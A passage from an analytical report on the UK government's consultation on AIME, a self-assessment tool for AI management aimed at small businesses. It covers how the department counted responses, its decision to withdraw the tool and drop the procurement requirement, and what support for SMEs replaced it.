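ICAEW suggested involving insurers, as Cyber Essentials has done. The evaluation cites a finding that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. Careful firms may be more likely to get certified, so the scheme may not account for the whole difference. Insurers have reason to care about the difference whatever its cause, but there was no comparable claims record for AIME.

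CIPL's proposal to accept other certifications would mainly have helped companies that already had them. A multinational certified against ISO/IEC 42001 would have been exempt from completing AIME, while a start-up without certification would still have had to complete it. That is a small disadvantage for the start-up, since certification takes much more work than the questionnaire.

CIPL also recommended giving AIME more weight in decisions about higher-risk systems, and perhaps making it voluntary for the lowest-risk ones. DSIT reported that other respondents suggested varying the requirements by the size of the supplier or the value of the contract. Risk is the better criterion, because even a small supplier's software can do serious harm. A five-person company might sell a council the software that helps decide who gets housing, and that software could wrongly rank an applicant last.

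Risk-based weighting would also have suited the LGA's outside checks, because it would have reserved the most expensive scrutiny for the systems that could do the most harm. Small suppliers of high-risk AI would then have faced the largest bills relative to their income, so they would have most needed the support that CIPD wanted.

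## What did the government decide, and do the responses explain it?

DSIT avoided all of these costs by dropping both the requirement and the tool. It published its response on 6 February 2026, just over a year after the consultation closed, but the PDF is dated December 2025. DSIT did not explain the year's wait or the difference between the two dates.

### How DSIT counted the responses

Of the 65 responses, 61 came through an online survey and 4 by email. Respondents included businesses of all sizes, trade associations, professional bodies, academics and legal services. DSIT reviewed every answer to the open questions and labelled the points people made so that it could group similar ones into themes. It described the level of support in phrases such as "vast majority", "most" and "a few", and gave no count for any question.

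Respondents could skip questions, so an "overwhelming majority" might be 58 people out of 65 or 18 out of 20. DSIT also didn't separate the answers by type of respondent, which matters most for its finding of mixed views on whether the tool was too burdensome. If SMEs were divided, the draft may have needed only modest changes. If SMEs found it burdensome and consultants and academics didn't, it was failing its intended users. Nor did DSIT explain how it treated collective responses, so the 49 people in the Cripps exercise may have counted the same as one individual respondent. Even exact counts would have covered only those who chose to reply, not small businesses in general.

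The most important missing number is how many respondents wanted separate routes through the questionnaire, because DSIT based its decision partly on that request. DSIT attributed the idea to "many respondents" in the executive summary, but wrote only "a number of responses" in its account of the answers on structure.

DSIT grouped the findings under general impressions, structure and format, the assessment questions, and proportionality and procurement. The vast majority considered AIME valuable, though some worried about its technical language. The vast majority also found the layout sensible, and an overwhelming majority liked the planned decision tree. Most respondents thought none of the assessment questions was entirely unnecessary, but technical or subjective ones were hard to answer, as were those about AI bought from someone else. Some found the data protection questions too generic,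 while others wanted more of them. A few saw little value in asking how often a firm reviews its AI policy because they thought the quality of the review mattered more. Most respondents thought requiring AIME in procurement would be a strong incentive but could harm competition by burdening SMEs. Many believed careful implementation would limit the harm.

### The decision

DSIT announced that it "will not be publishing AIME" and therefore will not make it a requirement for suppliers. This announcement appears near the end of the response, in the reply on procurement. Someone who read only the executive summary could miss it, because there DSIT wrote that it planned to "refine our approach" and develop guidance for SMEs. DSIT left the draft on the consultation page, so firms can still read the questions, but they won't get the ratings or recommended actions that were supposed to follow.

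Any new guidance will concentrate on SMEs that deploy AI and on the basic governance they need. DSIT was less definite about this by the end of its response. In the summary, it planned to develop guidance "focused solely" on these matters. In the closing section, it described the focus as "primarily" on them and said the feedback would inform "any work we undertake". It gave no date and did not decide on a format.

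When DSIT opened the consultation, it promised to use the responses to "further refine the AIME tool", and for most of 2025 it appeared to be doing so. techUK invited members to a half-day workshop where DSIT would present the feedback and participants would comment on revisions to the tool, with expressions of interest due by 29 August. On 14 November the minister Lloyd (2025) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a House of Lords written answer, that DSIT was "currently revising the guidance".

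In *Small Businesses*, a Commons written answer of 10 December, the business minister McDougall (2025) listed AIME among the help that DSIT had already published for SMEs. DSIT had published only the consultation draft, and the PDF announcing that there would be no final version is also dated December 2025. DSIT may have made that decision late, or made it earlier without telling the business department, but the published record doesn't show which.

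### What respondents asked for and what they got

DSIT agreed with much of the criticism, but agreement rarely led to a commitment.

| Request | DSIT's reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Separate routes by size and role | Will "consider" this when designing future guidance | Possible |
| Simpler language | Agrees, and will "look to ensure" that terms suit non-specialists | Stated aim |
| Recommended actions and templates | Agrees, and will "explore" templates and online tools | Possible |
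| Examples and case studies | Will "consider" including them | Possible |
| Guidance on monitoring AI after deployment | Will "consider" technical guidance | Possible |
| Links to specific laws and standards | Not appropriate, though sector-specific guidance may be worth exploring | Refused |
| Questions on staff skills and training | No direct reply | Open |
| An audit of suppliers' answers | No direct reply | Lapsed with the requirement |
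| Lighter or later requirements for small suppliers | Feedback will "inform future policy considerations" | Lapsed with the requirement |

DSIT's only firm decisions were not to publish the tool, not to require it in procurement and not to link it to particular laws. Its promise to consider case studies for future guidance commits it to very little, since it hasn't committed to a date for that guidance.

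DSIT refused to add the legal links because there are so many relevant laws and standards and they change so often. Keeping the links current would take work, and an outdated link could mislead a small firm. But the draft already relied on data protection law in its section on that subject and in its 72-hour limit for replying to concerns. A short list of the main laws, with the date of the last check, would have been manageable on a government website. Small firms seem to want this kind of help. In a 2026 survey by the Federation of Small Businesses, covered by Asian Trader, 31% said support to use AI legally, ethically and responsibly would help, and 34% said better guidance on implementing AI would encourage them to adopt it.

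### Was the tool too broad to repair?

DSIT's main stated reason was that AIME was meant to suit organisations of every size and role, and so "struggled to meet the diverse needs of different users". This is a fair description of the draft, because a ten-person firm with a bought-in chatbot had to answer questions that only the chatbot's developer could have answered well.

It is a weaker explanation for withdrawing the tool. Respondents who raised the problem also proposed giving different users different routes. DSIT reported no requests to abandon AIME. Responsible AI UK called it "a valuable first step" for SMEs and start-ups, and ICAEW, which was much more critical, suggested ways to rewrite it.

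DSIT also understated how much the draft took account of organisations' size. In the guidance published with the draft, DSIT described AIME as "primarily intended" for SMEs and start-ups, and suggested that larger organisations use it for individual divisions or subsidiaries. The draft was broad mainly in the roles it covered, since a company that trains models would have answered much the same questions as a shop that subscribes to one.

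There is still a good case for starting again. If DSIT had distinguished developers, deployers and firms that do both, and then small organisations from large ones, it would have had six versions to write and keep up to date. Each might have needed its own ratings and recommended actions, which DSIT had not published for even one version. A short guide for small deployers would be far easier to maintain and might suit them better than a questionnaire. A firm that can't see its vendor's training data gains little from answering "not for any", but a list of documents to request from the vendor could help it. DSIT did not make this argument about format, although respondents' wish for templates and worked examples gives it some support.

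However, DSIT didn't need to build all six versions at once. It could have moved item 6.1, on whether a firm trains or fine-tunes its own systems, to the beginning and released the deployers' route first. The decision tree was well suited to this. Respondents liked it, and some pointed out that it could support several routes. Most of the other fixes were edits, such as plainer wording, an "I don't know" option and a few items about requesting information from vendors. DSIT would have had to write the recommended actions, but it will need to write something similar for any new guidance. The result would have been close to what DSIT now proposes for SMEs, and would have built on a draft that had already been through three pilots and a consultation.

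The objections to compulsory use don't explain the withdrawal either. DSIT ruled out the procurement requirement because it was not publishing the tool. It could have dealt with the worries about competition and about bidders giving false answers by publishing AIME for voluntary use only.

Narrowing the guidance to deployment also leaves out start-ups that develop AI, a group DSIT had specifically invited to respond. DSIT directs organisations at other stages to other resources. That may work for a start-up that needs funding or technical advice, but a five-person company that fine-tunes a model for councils would still need to know how to document its training data, which the draft had covered.

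On the published evidence, the responses do much more to explain why DSIT wanted to change AIME than why it gave up on the tool. DSIT's second stated reason, that other support existed for firms adopting AI, did not come from the consultation findings it reported. Any other explanation is conjecture. Officials may have lacked the staff to finish the ratings, or ministers may have cared more about getting firms to use AI than about how they managed it. techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026) describes a "deliberate shift" in government policy from ambition to adoption. But it dates the shift to a summit in June 2026, four months after the decision, so it is at best a hint about DSIT's thinking in 2025.

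### Could existing support take its place?

The support DSIT had in mind was mainly BridgeAI, a programme run by the public innovation agency Innovate UK. DSIT cited the programme's "AI Adoption Framework" and mentioned exploring the development of AI Adoption Hubs. The OECD describes the hubs as part of BridgeAI in its catalogue of national AI policies. The government launched BridgeAI in April 2023 and expanded it in the autumn 2025 budget. The hubs connect businesses with AI experts, train staff, fund new AI services and give access to adoption frameworks. Organisations compete for grants, which typically range from £25,000 to £350,000. A café owner who pays for a chatbot is unlikely to enter such a competition, though the training might be useful.

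In June 2026 DSIT announced a further £100 million to expand BridgeAI, according to SME Web's *Government announces £200 million in funding to help businesses adopt AI*. The money was for connecting firms with experts and training, which could include advice on governance.

The closest substitute for part of AIME is a framework in *AI Governance for Business*, published in March 2026. Organisations can use it to write structured profiles of the ways they use AI and keep them in a consistent catalogue. The final version adds guidance on identifying and reducing risks, so the framework covers much of the same material as AIME's sections on records and risk assessment. The first version appeared in January 2025, while the AIME consultation was still open, with worked cases from BridgeAI's four priority sectors: agriculture, construction, the creative industries and transport. This supports DSIT's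 claim that help already existed. But a firm has to write its own description of each use of AI, which takes more effort than choosing "yes" or "no".

### The promised guidance

A search in early December 2026 found no replacement for AIME, and no sign that the organisations whose submissions are discussed above had published a reaction to its withdrawal. Asked in March what the government was doing to support the responsible uptake of AI by SMEs, Lloyd (2026), in *Small Businesses*, pointed to a digital adoption taskforce, industry roundtables and local pilots. This was the first sign that the replacement was not a priority, because the answer did not mention new governance guidance, which DSIT had raised as a possibility less than six weeks earlier.

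In July the government broke up DSIT. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AI strategy and for AI adoption in the public sector moved to the Cabinet Office. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reported in September that the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had kept some AI policy, including growth and innovation, and that the government had yet to settle which departments would take a few remaining policy areas. The Cabinet Office did not say who would take over the guidance for SMEs. The business department seems the natural choice, but it was not then responsible for procurement or AI strategy, so a new version of the original plan would need agreement from more than one department.

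Business leaders continued to ask for similar help. Six days after the break-up, Geldart and Young (2026) wrote to the new AI minister on behalf of the Institute of Directors. They did not mention AIME, but one of their three priorities was to strengthen "the governance and assurance frameworks that enable organisations to use AI with confidence".

Work on third-party AI assurance went further. Besides the AI Assurance Platform and the AI Essentials tools, DSIT had planned a roadmap to increase the supply of outside assessors, which it published in September 2025 as the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. By contrast, DSIT abandoned the first of the tools and did not mention the platform in its consultation response. A year after the roadmap came out, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), a consortium chaired by BCS was working on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework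 and an account of the information that assessors need from developers. This work could eventually supply the qualified assessors that the LGA's proposal for third-party verification would have needed, but it gives small firms no instructions on managing their own AI.

techUK also reported that procurement teams increasingly treat AI governance as a contractual requirement. If so, dropping AIME may not have spared small suppliers the paperwork. They could face a different set of questions from each buyer, whereas a common form would have let them prepare one set of answers. No one has published figures on how often this happens.

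The government's most recent offer to small firms is meant to help them buy and use technology. On 1 December 2026, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced training and discounts from 17 technology and finance companies, including half-price use of BT's AI receptionist for six months (*Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses save*, 2026). The government also promoted a free toolkit that helps small businesses defend themselves against phishing, hacking and ransomware. The toolkit is useful protection, but it doesn't help a firm check whether the AI receptionist gives callers correct answers.

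Outside government, Manchester Metropolitan University announced a free charter in November 2026 that offers businesses practical support to manage the risks of AI and build trust (*New charter helps SMEs to adopt AI responsibly*, 2026).
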